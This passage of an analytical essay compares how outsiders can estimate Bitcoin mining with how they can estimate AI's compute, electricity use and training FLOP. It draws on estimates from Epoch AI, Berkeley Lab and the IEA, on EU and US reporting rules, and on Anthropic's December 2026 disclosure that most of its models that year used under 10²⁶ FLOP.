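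Different chips are also hard to compare on one scale. Kiffer and colleagues gathered published hashrates for 12 GPUs to convert hashes from one function to another, and for one of the functions the conversion factor ranged from 0.37 to 0.69 depending on the card. H100-equivalents have a similar weakness, because Epoch AI calculates them from each chip's maximum speed in 8-bit arithmetic, and the chips could rank differently on a job that uses 16-bit numbers.

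### AI developers can run at a loss

A miner can compare each day's income with that day's electricity bill. A model earns nothing until the developer has finished training it and found customers, so there is no daily income to compare with the cost of training. Investors can cover that cost in the meantime. Epoch AI attributes the fast growth in compute at OpenAI and Anthropic to growth in both revenue and funding.

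Money still sets some limit, since a developer cannot spend more than it earns, raises and borrows. But a hypothetical developer with $10 billion in revenue and $20 billion from investors could spend three times its revenue, or spread the investors' money over several years. The price of electricity is an even weaker guide. With the allowances for servers and cooling used earlier, an H100 draws about 1.5 kW, which costs 15 cents an hour at 10 cents per kWh, so anyone who values an hour of the chip's time at more than that will keep it on.

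### AI compute is concentrated, mostly in cloud companies

Bitcoin mining had many operators, but its hardware supply was concentrated. The Cambridge Centre estimates that three makers supplied at least 85% of mining hardware.

AI is also concentrated among a few operators. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. These are mostly not the firms whose models regulators worry about. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic do not own most of the compute they use. It also cannot attribute a significant minority of the world's AI compute to any of the main groups of owners. That is why it publishes separate estimates of who uses the chips, described in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

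Renting could help a regulator, because a second firm then has a record. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that compute providers could verify a developer's usage without revealing proprietary details. I think this is the strongest argument for measuring AI more easily than mining, since

 no miner's landlord or electricity supplier had a comparable record of hashing. A provider would know how many chips a customer rented and for how long. It would not necessarily know what the customer ran on them, and a developer could split its work among several providers.

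Having few firms to survey makes it easier to notice when one hasn't answered, but harder to keep each firm's figures confidential. If only three firms report, each can subtract its own figure from a published total to learn the combined figure for the other two.

### Secrecy and the incentive to understate

CCRI explains that miners also keep secrets, hiding their locations and electricity prices because sharing them would attract competitors. But China's ban showed that hiding this information does not distort the network's total hashrate.

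AI developers have reasons to keep the compute figures that regulators want secret. In March 2025 the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reported that Anthropic had told him Claude Sonnet 3.7 would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model, which gives an upper limit but no estimate. Competitors can learn about a developer's costs and methods from its compute figures. A legal threshold gives developers another reason to disclose little, since one that reports slightly less compute may avoid the legal duties altogether. A Bitcoin miner could not gain in that way from a low estimate of the network.

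### What data AI measurement would need

| Feature | Bitcoin | Ethereum before the Merge | Advanced AI | Effect on measuring AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public count of work | Yes | Yes | No | Strongly against |
| Hardware with one use | Yes | Mostly no | No | Against |
| Losses force a shutdown | Often | Weakly, while revenue was high | Rarely | Against |
| Few firms to ask | Hardware makers only | Chip makers, who could not identify miners | Chip makers, cloud companies and developers | In favour |
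| Little reason to hide the key figure | Yes, and hiding was impossible | Yes, and hiding was impossible | No | Against |

Of these features, only concentration makes AI compute easier to measure, and it helps only if the firms hand over their records. AI has no public count of work done, so someone has to log each training run as it happens, either in operations or in chips and hours. Because the same chips are also used for research and for running finished models, the log has to separate training from those uses and record the number format and utilisation. Company accounts can be used to expose an impossible claim, but they are too imprecise to replace the log.

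Because developers have an incentive to understate their compute use, a regulator also needs a record from someone else, most obviously the cloud company that owns the chips. If a developer owns its chips, the regulator would have to check its reports against chip sales or electricity meters instead.

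## How well can outsiders estimate AI's electricity use?

Outsiders know roughly how many AI chips exist and how much power each can draw, but they cannot see how heavily the chips are used. Researchers have argued over the electricity used by one training project, one chatbot query and the whole sector, and most of the disagreement is due to this missing information.

### A training estimate that was 88 times too high

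The first widely quoted figures came from Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. Their most famous estimate was for an architecture search run by Google, in which software tries out many designs for a model and keeps the best. They estimated that the search emitted about 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, roughly what five cars emit over their lifetimes. Google had published the number of training steps but not the electricity used, so they assumed that each step took as long as it would with the full-size model, on ordinary graphics chips in an average US data centre.

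*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), by David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, put the search at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the earlier estimate of 284. A factor of about 19 came from Google having tested the designs on a small stand-in model. The rest, nearly a factor of five, came from Google's more efficient chips and data centre and its cleaner electricity. Many readers had also taken the 284 tonnes as the emissions from training a typical model, but a search happens once and others can reuse its result.

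The 2019 estimate used sound arithmetic but was wrong because it filled gaps in the data with averages. Google could correct it because the company had the records, but outsiders then had to trust those records. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) reported that when papers omitted their emissions, other people's estimates had been wrong by factors of 100 to 100,000. The paper recommended that researchers publish emissions with their results.

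### Electricity per chatbot query

For about two years, the usual figure for one ChatGPT query was 3 watt-hours (Wh), supposedly ten times as much as a Google search. It came from a 2023 article by de Vries of Digiconomist. Epoch AI traced the number to an estimate of ChatGPT's computing costs that assumed 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output per query, or about 3,000 and 1,500 words. De Vries had also assumed that the servers always drew their maximum power.

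Epoch AI redid the calculation in 2025 for GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. It assumed an answer of 500 tokens and a model that uses 100 billion parameters to produce each token. At two FLOP per parameter, the answer takes 10¹⁴ FLOP, which an H100 chip at peak speed would finish in a tenth of a second. Epoch AI assumed 10% utilisation for this kind of work, so the answer takes one second. Including its share of the server's and building's power, an H100 draws up to about 1,500 watts, and Epoch AI assumed 70% of that on average. One second at 1,050 watts is about 0.3 Wh.

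OpenAI had published none of these inputs, and the estimate changes in proportion to each of them. Answers in one large collection of chatbot conversations averaged about 260 tokens, which would cut the 0.3 Wh estimate by almost half. Utilisation of 5% would double it. Epoch AI says other reasonable assumptions give 0.1 to 4 Wh, a range that includes the 3 Wh estimate it was correcting. Pasting in a long document raises the estimate to about 2.5 Wh for 10,000 tokens of input and almost 40 Wh for 100,000.

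Prices gave Epoch AI some evidence of low utilisation. Several companies sell access to Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download, at an average of $3.50 per million output tokens. At peak speed, renting the H100s needed to produce those tokens would cost about 22 cents. If competition had removed all profit, and rent were the only cost, the chips would be running at about 6% of peak. De Vries reasoned about miners in much the same way, and both estimates share the weakness of assuming no profit. Any profit margin means that the chips' true utilisation is higher.

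Luccioni and colleagues measured about 4 Wh per query on a real system running BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. That did not settle the matter either, because their research installation handled few requests and processed them one at a time, while commercial services process many together.

### What the companies' figures include

In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a blog post that the average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 Wh. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomed a number to compare with the estimates but objected that much was missing from it. Altman gave the figure without specifying which models or kinds of query the average covers, or whether it counts cooling and idle servers.

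Google followed in August with a documented method. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) gives 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt in the Gemini app. This figure includes the AI chips, the computers that host them, machines kept idle in reserve, and data centre overhead. It excludes model training and requests for images and video.

| Figure | Wh per query | What it covers |
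|---|---|---|
| De Vries, 2023 | 3 | ChatGPT, with long answers and servers at full power |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 0.3 | A typical GPT-4o text query, including servers and building |
| Altman, June 2025 | 0.34 | "Average" ChatGPT query, boundary not stated |
| Google, August 2025 | 0.24 | Median Gemini text prompt, including idle machines and building |
| Epoch AI, July 2026 | 0.6 | A 100-word message to a free chatbot, including a share of development |

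The three figures from 2025 are close, but Altman gave an average and Google gave a median. If nine prompts in ten used 0.24 Wh and the tenth used 10 Wh, the median would be 0.24 Wh and the average about 1.2 Wh. Multiplying Google's figure by the number of prompts therefore doesn't give Gemini's total electricity use.

The date of an estimate matters as much for AI as it did for Bitcoin. Google reported that the energy used by its median prompt had fallen 33-fold in one year, which implies about 8 Wh a year earlier. That is more than twice the 3 Wh that Epoch AI found too high for ChatGPT. Google's older service may have had a less efficient model and more idle machines per user, so the comparison does not show that de Vries was right. But it suggests that part of the tenfold gap between the 2023 and 2025 figures was real improvement, and Epoch AI attributes some of the gap to newer chips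 and smaller models.

Including a share of the energy spent on developing the model roughly doubles the figure, to 0.6 Wh, according to Epoch AI's guide *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). A company that added only the final training run would miss most of the development energy. At the three developers for which Ostrovsky gives data, OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the final run accounted for less than a quarter of spending on computing for research and development.

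Even an exact figure for the energy used by a text query would be of little help in estimating AI's total electricity use. Epoch AI calculated that a billion ChatGPT messages a day at 0.3 Wh each would need about 12.5 MW around the clock. Ostrovsky puts AI's worldwide power use in mid-2026 at tens of gigawatts, more than a thousand times as much. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that generating video, long reasoning and work by AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times the energy of a simple text query.

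### Counting chips from the factory

Companies could add up their own AI electricity use, and Google once came close to doing so. In 2022 its researchers reported that machine learning had accounted for 10% to 15% of the company's energy use between 2019 and 2021. De Vries-Gao (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, notes that no other big technology company had disclosed such a figure, and that Google has since stopped disclosing one, calling the distinction between AI and other work "not meaningful". De Vries-Gao is the same de Vries, now using a longer name.

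He had estimated Bitcoin's electricity use from miners' revenue, but for AI he started from a bottleneck in chip production. Almost all advanced AI chips need a step called CoWoS packaging, which joins the processor and its memory in a single unit, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does most of it. TSMC said repeatedly in 2023 and 2024 that customers wanted more than it could supply, so its capacity is a fair guide to how many chips were made.

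Analysts put that capacity at 327,400 wafers in 2024 and attributed 48% of it to Nvidia. A wafer is a disc of silicon that is cut into parts for many chips. De Vries-Gao subtracted 43,000 wafers for Nvidia's new Blackwell chips, which left 115,059. At 29 chips per wafer, those would have produced about 3.3 million chips of the H100's generation. He did similar calculations for 2023, for the Blackwell wafers and for Nvidia's competitor AMD, then multiplied the number of each type of chip by its rated power, for a total of 3.8 GW.

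Nvidia and AMD used only 57% of the packaging capacity over the two years. Most of the rest went into custom chips, such as Google's, whose specifications are secret. If those draw power in proportion to the wafers they use, the total is 6.7 GW. The rest of each server adds 79%, which makes 12.0 GW. De Vries-Gao assumed that the hardware would draw 65% of its rated power on average and that PUE was 1.2, which gives 9.4 GW, or 82 TWh a year. Nvidia and AMD alone come to 46 TWh. He compared the range of 46 to 82 TWh with the 415 TWh that all data centres used in 2024 and concluded that AI hardware might account for 11% to 20%. But his range is for 2025, when the IEA estimates that data centres used 485 TWh, so the share would be about 9% to 17%, not counting any chips made during 2025.

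His method depends on analysts' estimates of the wafer count, because TSMC confirmed only that its capacity more than doubled in 2024. He made some cautious assumptions, such as seven Blackwell chips per wafer when Morgan Stanley's analysts expected 14. Varying the load from 55% to 75% and PUE from 1.1 to 1.3 changes the result by about a quarter either way.

He calculated that if output doubled again in 2025, AI hardware could draw 23 GW by the end of that year, slightly more than Cambridge's preliminary figure of 21.7 GW for Bitcoin mining that December. His university, VU Amsterdam, later compared the 23 GW with the United Kingdom's average electricity consumption. But his figure was for the hardware installed by the end of the year, so average consumption over 2025 would have been lower.

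His forecasts have not always been too high. In 2023 he projected that the AI servers Nvidia would be shipping by 2027 could use at least 85.4 TWh a year, as Scientific American's *The AI Boom Could Use a Shocking Amount of Electricity* reported. By his later method, hardware made before the end of 2024 could use nearly that much.

### Berkeley's model of US data centres

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, models every kind of data centre equipment rather than AI chips alone. Its *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, and projects 649 TWh for 2030. Setting every uncertain input to its lowest or highest value gives a range of 521 to 843 TWh for 2030.

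| Assumption | de Vries-Gao | Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | AI hardware made in 2023 and 2024, worldwide | All US data centres except cryptocurrency mines |
| Number of chips | Packaging capacity | Market analysts' shipment data |
| Rest of the server | Adds 79% to the chips' power | Rated power of each type of server |
| Average load | 65% | Training 80%, inference rising to 20% by 2030 |
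| Power when idle | Not modelled separately | 20% of rated power |
| PUE | 1.2 | 1.145 in 2024, 1.136 in 2030, for AI sites |
| Working life | No retirements | 5 years |

Both works use "utilisation" to mean the load, not the share of peak speed. Smith and colleagues count a chip in active training as nearly 100% busy, even though it runs well below its peak speed.

Their load assumptions imply a much lower power draw than de Vries-Gao's. They expect training to take about 20% of AI servers' power in 2030, which makes the average load about 32%. Even if a busy server draws its full rated power and an idle one draws 20% of it, the average draw is about 46% of rated power. Applying that average to de Vries-Gao's hardware would cut his estimate from 82 TWh to about 58 TWh.

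The two works' chip counts also conflict. Berkeley's data show about 7 million AI chips shipped in the United States in 2024, of which 73%, or 5.1 million, were GPUs. De Vries-Gao calculates about 4.0 million from Nvidia and AMD for the whole world. Berkeley's count may include simpler GPUs that need no CoWoS packaging, or chips that TSMC packaged earlier. For custom chips, Smith and colleagues had only worldwide figures and assumed they all went to the United States, although Google, for example, also runs its chips in the Netherlands and Taiwan.

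Shipment data also change. IDC, the market research firm that supplied most of them, has cut some forecasts for 2030 by as much as half while raising its revenue forecast, because it now expects fewer but more powerful chips. It has also revised its figures for past years. The laboratory's previous edition gave 176 TWh for 2023, the figure quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). The new edition estimates that consumption grew 14% to 192 TWh in 2024, which implies about 168 TWh for 2023. This 5% revision is small compared with those Cambridge made for Bitcoin, but it shows that figures for past years are still estimates.

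Some estimates appear to conflict only because one gives power capacity and the other gives average use. Ostrovsky writes that US AI data centres could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade. Smith and colleagues expect AI servers to use 55% of the 649 TWh, which is an average of only 41 GW. Servers that draw 46% of their rated power on average would need about 89 GW of rated capacity to use that much electricity, or about 100 GW with overhead.

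### The IEA's lower projection

The IEA estimated in April 2026 that data centres worldwide used 485 TWh in 2025, up 17% in a year, and projected that they would use 950 TWh in 2030. It also estimated that consumption at AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025. The IEA counts whole buildings in that category, while Berkeley counts servers and de Vries-Gao counts chips, so their figures for "AI electricity" measure different things.

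Smith and colleagues describe the IEA's method as broadly consistent with their own, but in its 2025 edition the IEA projected about 430 TWh for the United States in 2030, a third less than their 649 TWh. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about how many servers and chips companies will buy. The IEA says its 2026 projection remains close to the earlier one.

The latest Berkeley and IEA estimates of data center electricity use are hard to reconcile. Berkeley's US figure for 2024, 192 TWh, is 46% of the IEA's world total of 415 TWh. Their 2030 projections, 649 TWh for the US and 950 TWh for the world, would raise that share to 68%. US use would more than triple in six years, while use in the rest of the world would grow by only about 35%. Either the IEA's world total is too low or Berkeley's US figure is too high. Berkeley assumes that all custom chips stay in the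 US, which suggests that an overestimate of US use explains at least part of the discrepancy.

### What data centres have to report

The European Union requires more data from operators than the United States does. Since 2024, operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment have had to report on them. They report to their national regulator, which passes the data to the European Commission, according to the Green Web Foundation, which campaigns for a fossil-free internet. The trade association EUDCA lists four categories of data: general information about the site, energy and sustainability, computing equipment, and data traffic. Operators have to report only equipment installed since 6 June 2024. This limit probably leaves out less information about AI than about older kinds of computing.

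The Commission published its analysis of the first round as the *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) and provides aggregated data on an online dashboard. None of the four categories separates AI from other work. As with Cambridge's survey of miners, adding up the sites that reported does not give a total for the whole population. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology industry association, opposed minimum efficiency standards for data centres, arguing that the scheme still lacked robust baseline data. The association has an interest in delaying standards, but operators had by then faced only two reporting deadlines, too few to establish a trend.

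In the United States, EIA has so far run pilots. In March 2026 EIA (2026) identified 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC, area, and asked each to report on at least one site. EIA's administrator (2026) explained in a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren that answers were voluntary and would not become official statistics. EIA planned a second round in at least three more states by the end of September. By late November, Voltgrid News had found no published results.

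EIA's proposed survey of all sites of 1 MW or more would go to about 1,400 respondents in 2027 and ask about the previous year. An H100 and its share of the server use about 1,275 watts, so 1 MW would power fewer than 800 chips, and the threshold would include any site large enough to matter for advanced AI. The notice does not say whether companies will have to answer, though EIA had told Warren that it planned a mandatory survey.

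Congress may add a second source. It passed a bill on 1 December that would require EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, the form it uses to collect data from utilities, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). Utilities bill from meters and have no reason to hide a customer's consumption, so their figures would be a useful check on what operators report. They would show how much electricity a site used but not what the computers did with it. De Vries-Gao points out in *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* that operators' own environmental reports have the same limitation.

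In the pilots, EIA asked companies to classify their data centres by type. If the final form keeps that question, EIA could publish a separate total for sites built for AI, but that total would leave out much AI work that runs alongside other computing at other sites.

### How hard the servers work

Company disclosures have narrowed the range of estimates for the electricity used by a simple text query from a factor of ten to less than a factor of 1.5. No company has disclosed its total AI electricity use, and de Vries-Gao's high estimate for AI as a whole is still almost twice his low one.

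The largest unknown is the load on inference servers, which run finished models. Smith and colleagues changed their assumptions one at a time to see how each affected the 2030 total. Assuming 15% fewer AI chip shipments lowered it by 10.8%, and assuming a working life one year shorter lowered it by 9.1%. Raising both the load of inference servers and their idle power from 20% to 30% added 20.6%.

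No published measurements establish the load. The previous edition assumed a 40% load for inference. The new edition halves that to 20% because industry experts told the laboratory that companies buy enough servers for the busiest hours and underuse them at other times. Smith and colleagues say verifiable data are still lacking.

Idle power is just as uncertain. The 20% figure comes from measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory, and an engineer at a major chip maker confirmed it. Other experts suggested it could reach 50% where operators keep servers ready to answer quickly. A server that is busy 20% of the time and draws full power when busy would average 36% of its rated power if idle power is 20%, and 60% if idle power is 50%. Across all AI servers in 2030, idle power of 50% would add about 45% to their electricity use. The laboratory's most pessimistic scenario goes no higher than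 30%.

An operator could replace these guesses with one ratio, a site's metered electricity divided by the rated power of its servers. EIA asked about both electricity use and servers in its pilots, but its notice for the 2027 survey does not list that survey's questions.

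## How well can outsiders estimate the compute of a training run?

If a developer publishes the type and number of its chips and the length of a training run, outsiders can usually estimate the compute to within a factor of three. If it publishes almost nothing, the margin is closer to a factor of thirty. Epoch AI gives these margins for its own estimates, and outsiders can rarely check them because developers seldom release the true figure.

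In December 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that most of the models it had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

### Counting the operations

Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it knows enough about the model. Processing one token of text takes about two FLOP per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Training therefore costs about six FLOP per parameter for every token:

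training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer trained on the same text twice, each token would count twice.

The formula is approximate. Epoch AI's worked example is the 2017 model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the design behind today's chatbots. Adding up the operations layer by layer gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The short formula, with 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion tokens, gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, 37% more. Most of the difference comes from the tables that turn words into numbers. They contain many parameters, which the computer looks up without doing any arithmetic. In a very large model these tables hold a tiny share of the parameters, so the formula is much closer.

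It also applies only to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models, divide many of their parameters into groups and send each token through only a few of the groups, so only the parameters that a token passes through count. If the invented model used an eighth of its parameters for each token, its training would take 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An outsider who knew its full size but took it for a dense model would overestimate this by a factor of eight.

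The compute used for reinforcement learning (RL) is even harder to estimate. Developers use RL after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In RL the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards the good attempts, so there is no fixed body of text to count. Writing each token takes about two FLOP per active parameter, and learning from it takes another six. At eight FLOP per active parameter, ten trillion tokens of attempts would nearly double the invented model's total compute. To estimate RL compute, an outsider would have to know how many attempts the model made and how long they were.

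Epoch AI's figure for a model's training compute includes pretraining and the compute of any earlier model the developer built on, but Epoch records later fine-tuning separately. Two people who agree on the compute used at every stage can still publish different totals if only one of them includes fine-tuning in the definition.

### Counting the hardware

The other method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, utilisation and training time. For ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, the developer published only that training took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic, at which a V100 can do 125 trillion FLOP per second, and estimated a total of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

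At the scale regulators care about, the assumed utilisation can determine whether a training run appears to cross a legal threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model on 30,000 H100s for 100 days. An H100 has a 16-bit peak of about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so the chips could do at most 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. The run takes about 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 25% utilisation and 1.3 × 10²⁶ at 50%. It reaches 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in some laws, at 39%, which is near the middle of the 30% to 50% range that Epoch AI considers typical. Two outsiders with the same correct facts about the chips and the dates could therefore disagree about whether the run crosses the threshold.

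The number format adds another factor of two. An H100 works twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so the same chips could do twice as many operations in the same 100 days. Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one.

### Working backwards from test scores

Developers of the most advanced models often don't publish the model's design or the hardware used to train it. In those cases, Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from the model's scores on standard tests. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models for which both are known, and finds the compute at which the curve reaches the closed model's score.

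Estimating a closed model's compute from its ability only works if the model turns compute into ability about as efficiently as the models it is compared with. Epoch AI tried to allow for this by comparing leading models from 2024 only with models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. But outsiders can't see how efficient a secret training method is, so a developer with better methods than its competitors will appear to have used more compute than it did.

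### How Epoch AI rates its confidence

Epoch AI labels its estimates with one of three levels of confidence. Each level stands for a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

| Label | Margin | Typical case | Range for an estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times either way | Everything reported, or only utilisation assumed | 3.3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Likely | 10 times either way | Some important details ambiguous | 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ |
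| Speculative | 31 times either way | Chips and duration largely guessed | 3.2 × 10²⁴ to 3.1 × 10²⁷ |

MedBERT, a medical language model, is in the middle group. Its developers reported using one V100 for one week, but left out details of the arithmetic that could change the compute estimate by a factor of four. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, is in the lowest group because Epoch AI had only second-hand reports of the chips and the training duration.

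The top of the speculative range is nearly a thousand times the bottom, about as wide as the first academic range for Bitcoin's electricity use. A label can also make a compute figure look less certain than it is, because it describes whichever is least certain of the compute, the number of parameters and the size of the training data.

Nobody can tell whether these ranges contain nine in ten true values until developers disclose enough of the true figures. One of the few tests so far was Google's correction of the 2019 emissions estimate, although that concerned emissions rather than compute. Another was Anthropic's 2025 statement that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, to which it added that future models would be much bigger. Willison also reported that the training cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which allows a rough check. If an hour of an H100 cost $2 and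 utilisation was 40%, $30 million would buy about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of 10²⁶.

Extrapolation has also gone wrong. Each generation of OpenAI's GPT models used to be roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue that pattern, but reports that it did not.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

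The disclosure came during an argument about how AI companies could agree to slow down. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with the company's loss figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it had drawbacks as a basis for limits.

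The post also included a statement, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that set new records. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the same point on social media that day. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, quotes him as writing that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, and that many of them needed far less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

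Kaplan explained that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in ability. He thought a developer might stay among the leaders without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. He added that compute was still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need a great deal of it for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

Anthropic's statement gives only an upper limit. It rules out an outside estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ for one of the models it covers, but it is compatible with both 9 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁵. The statement is therefore much less useful than Canaan's sales figures were to Cambridge.

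### Which models the statement may leave out

"Most" allows exceptions, and the exceptions could be the largest models. Claude models come in several sizes, and each counts equally towards "most". If a company released ten models in a year, seven of them small, it could truthfully make the same statement even if the three largest were all above 10²⁶, as long as one of the seven had set a record of some kind.

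Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs on the forum LessWrong, read McCandlish's statement closely in a reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*. It referred to models "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", which does not mean every such model. Nesov thought that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's two most capable lines, could have used more than 10²⁶, and that Opus 5.5 probably had too. He expected some Opus models to be below that threshold, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0.

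The statement also covers only released models. Kaplan's charts include three models that Anthropic had kept for internal use, from August, September and November 2026. The November model had the lowest loss of any on the chart, and according to 机器之心 it was the strongest that Anthropic was running internally. Its training compute could be above or below 10²⁶.

The totals seem to include RL and other post-training, according to a clarification on social media that the forum user backslashN reported. If so, estimates that counted only pretraining were further off than they looked, because Anthropic's ceiling also covers the later stages.

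Estimates also depend on how one counts the compute of a model built from an earlier one. Nesov guessed that Fable 5.2 was Fable 5.0 with more pretraining, and that some Opus models were related in a similar way. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on one model and then 4 × 10²⁵ more to turn it into the next. By Epoch AI's rule the second model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above 10²⁶, but a developer who counted only the extra training would put it at 4 × 10²⁵, which is below.

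### How people reacted

Epoch AI does not appear to have responded in the first day or so, and it had not made strong claims about these models. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that the compute of the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, but noted that it had limited data on closed models since early 2025. Outsiders usually put GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2023. Three years of growth at that rate would give 1.3 to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than ten times the ceiling on most of Anthropic's models. The trend may still describe the largest runs at some companies, but it was a poor guide to a typical leading model from Anthropic.

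The reaction on LessWrong was mostly worry. backslashN called it really bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would let developers publish their algorithmic advances on the assumption that monitors could watch every cluster big enough to exploit them. Another user replied that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumed. Nesov was less alarmed and thought how bad the news was depended on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods make training three times as efficient, matching it would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP.

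Anthropic's experience may not carry over to other companies. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish's belief that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, although he could not see their data. He also accepted that the disclosure would hurt Anthropic somewhat competitively, since AI companies usually keep these totals secret. The disclosure does support Anthropic's argument that lawmakers should lower the legal threshold and consider more than compute. But according to McCandlish, a lower threshold would cover more models from Anthropic than from most other developers, so understating its compute to escape regulation would make little sense.

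### How one estimate came out four times too high

Nesov's earlier work shows that outsiders can overestimate compute. He had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to pretrain, which corresponds to 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each, or 78 trillion tokens. After the disclosure he revised this to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, or 27 trillion tokens and about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Each of the two changes roughly halves the compute estimate.

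His estimate of the hardware fell only by half, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000, because he now thought Anthropic had trained in 16-bit arithmetic instead of 8-bit. An H100 takes twice as long to do a 16-bit operation as an 8-bit one.

Nesov had estimated the model's size partly from what it cost to run, which he calculated by subtracting an assumed profit margin from the known price per token. He had also assumed that the chips serving customers reached 60% to 70% of the performance their processors and memory allow. If they reach only about 40%, each operation costs more, so the same cost per token covers fewer operations and the model must be smaller. The method resembles de Vries's calculation of Bitcoin's electricity use from miners' revenue.

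Nesov chose his new assumptions to fit under Anthropic's ceiling, and several other combinations would have fitted equally well. The new figure is therefore not evidence that his method works.

### Is this the same error as Bitcoin's?

The old Cambridge index was too high because it assumed less efficient machines than miners were using. Outsiders can make a similar error when they infer a model's training compute from its ability. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold every year. At that rate, an analyst who bases an estimate on models a year older would overestimate the new model's compute about threefold, or about ninefold if the models are two years older.

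The rate of efficiency improvement may be changing. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses OpenAI has published for 13 of its models. Its measure of loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Larger training runs could explain part of the fall, so it does not measure efficiency directly. But compute estimates for late 2026 that assume the efficiency of 2025 models are likely to be too high.

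Cambridge's correction for 2021 was 14%, while Nesov's was a factor of four. Cambridge could start from the public hashrate, and makers' specifications put a firm limit on how efficient the mining fleet could be. Outsiders have no comparable public list for the efficiency of the best training methods.

Test scores are also a much worse measure of output than the hashrate, as Kaplan's charts show. The charts use Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a pretraining loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5, because RL had raised their scores without changing the loss. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but scored only 137, while o3 scored 149. Someone estimating compute from the scores would conclude that o3 was the larger run, while someone using the loss would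 conclude that GPT-4.5 was. Neither would know how much compute RL had taken.

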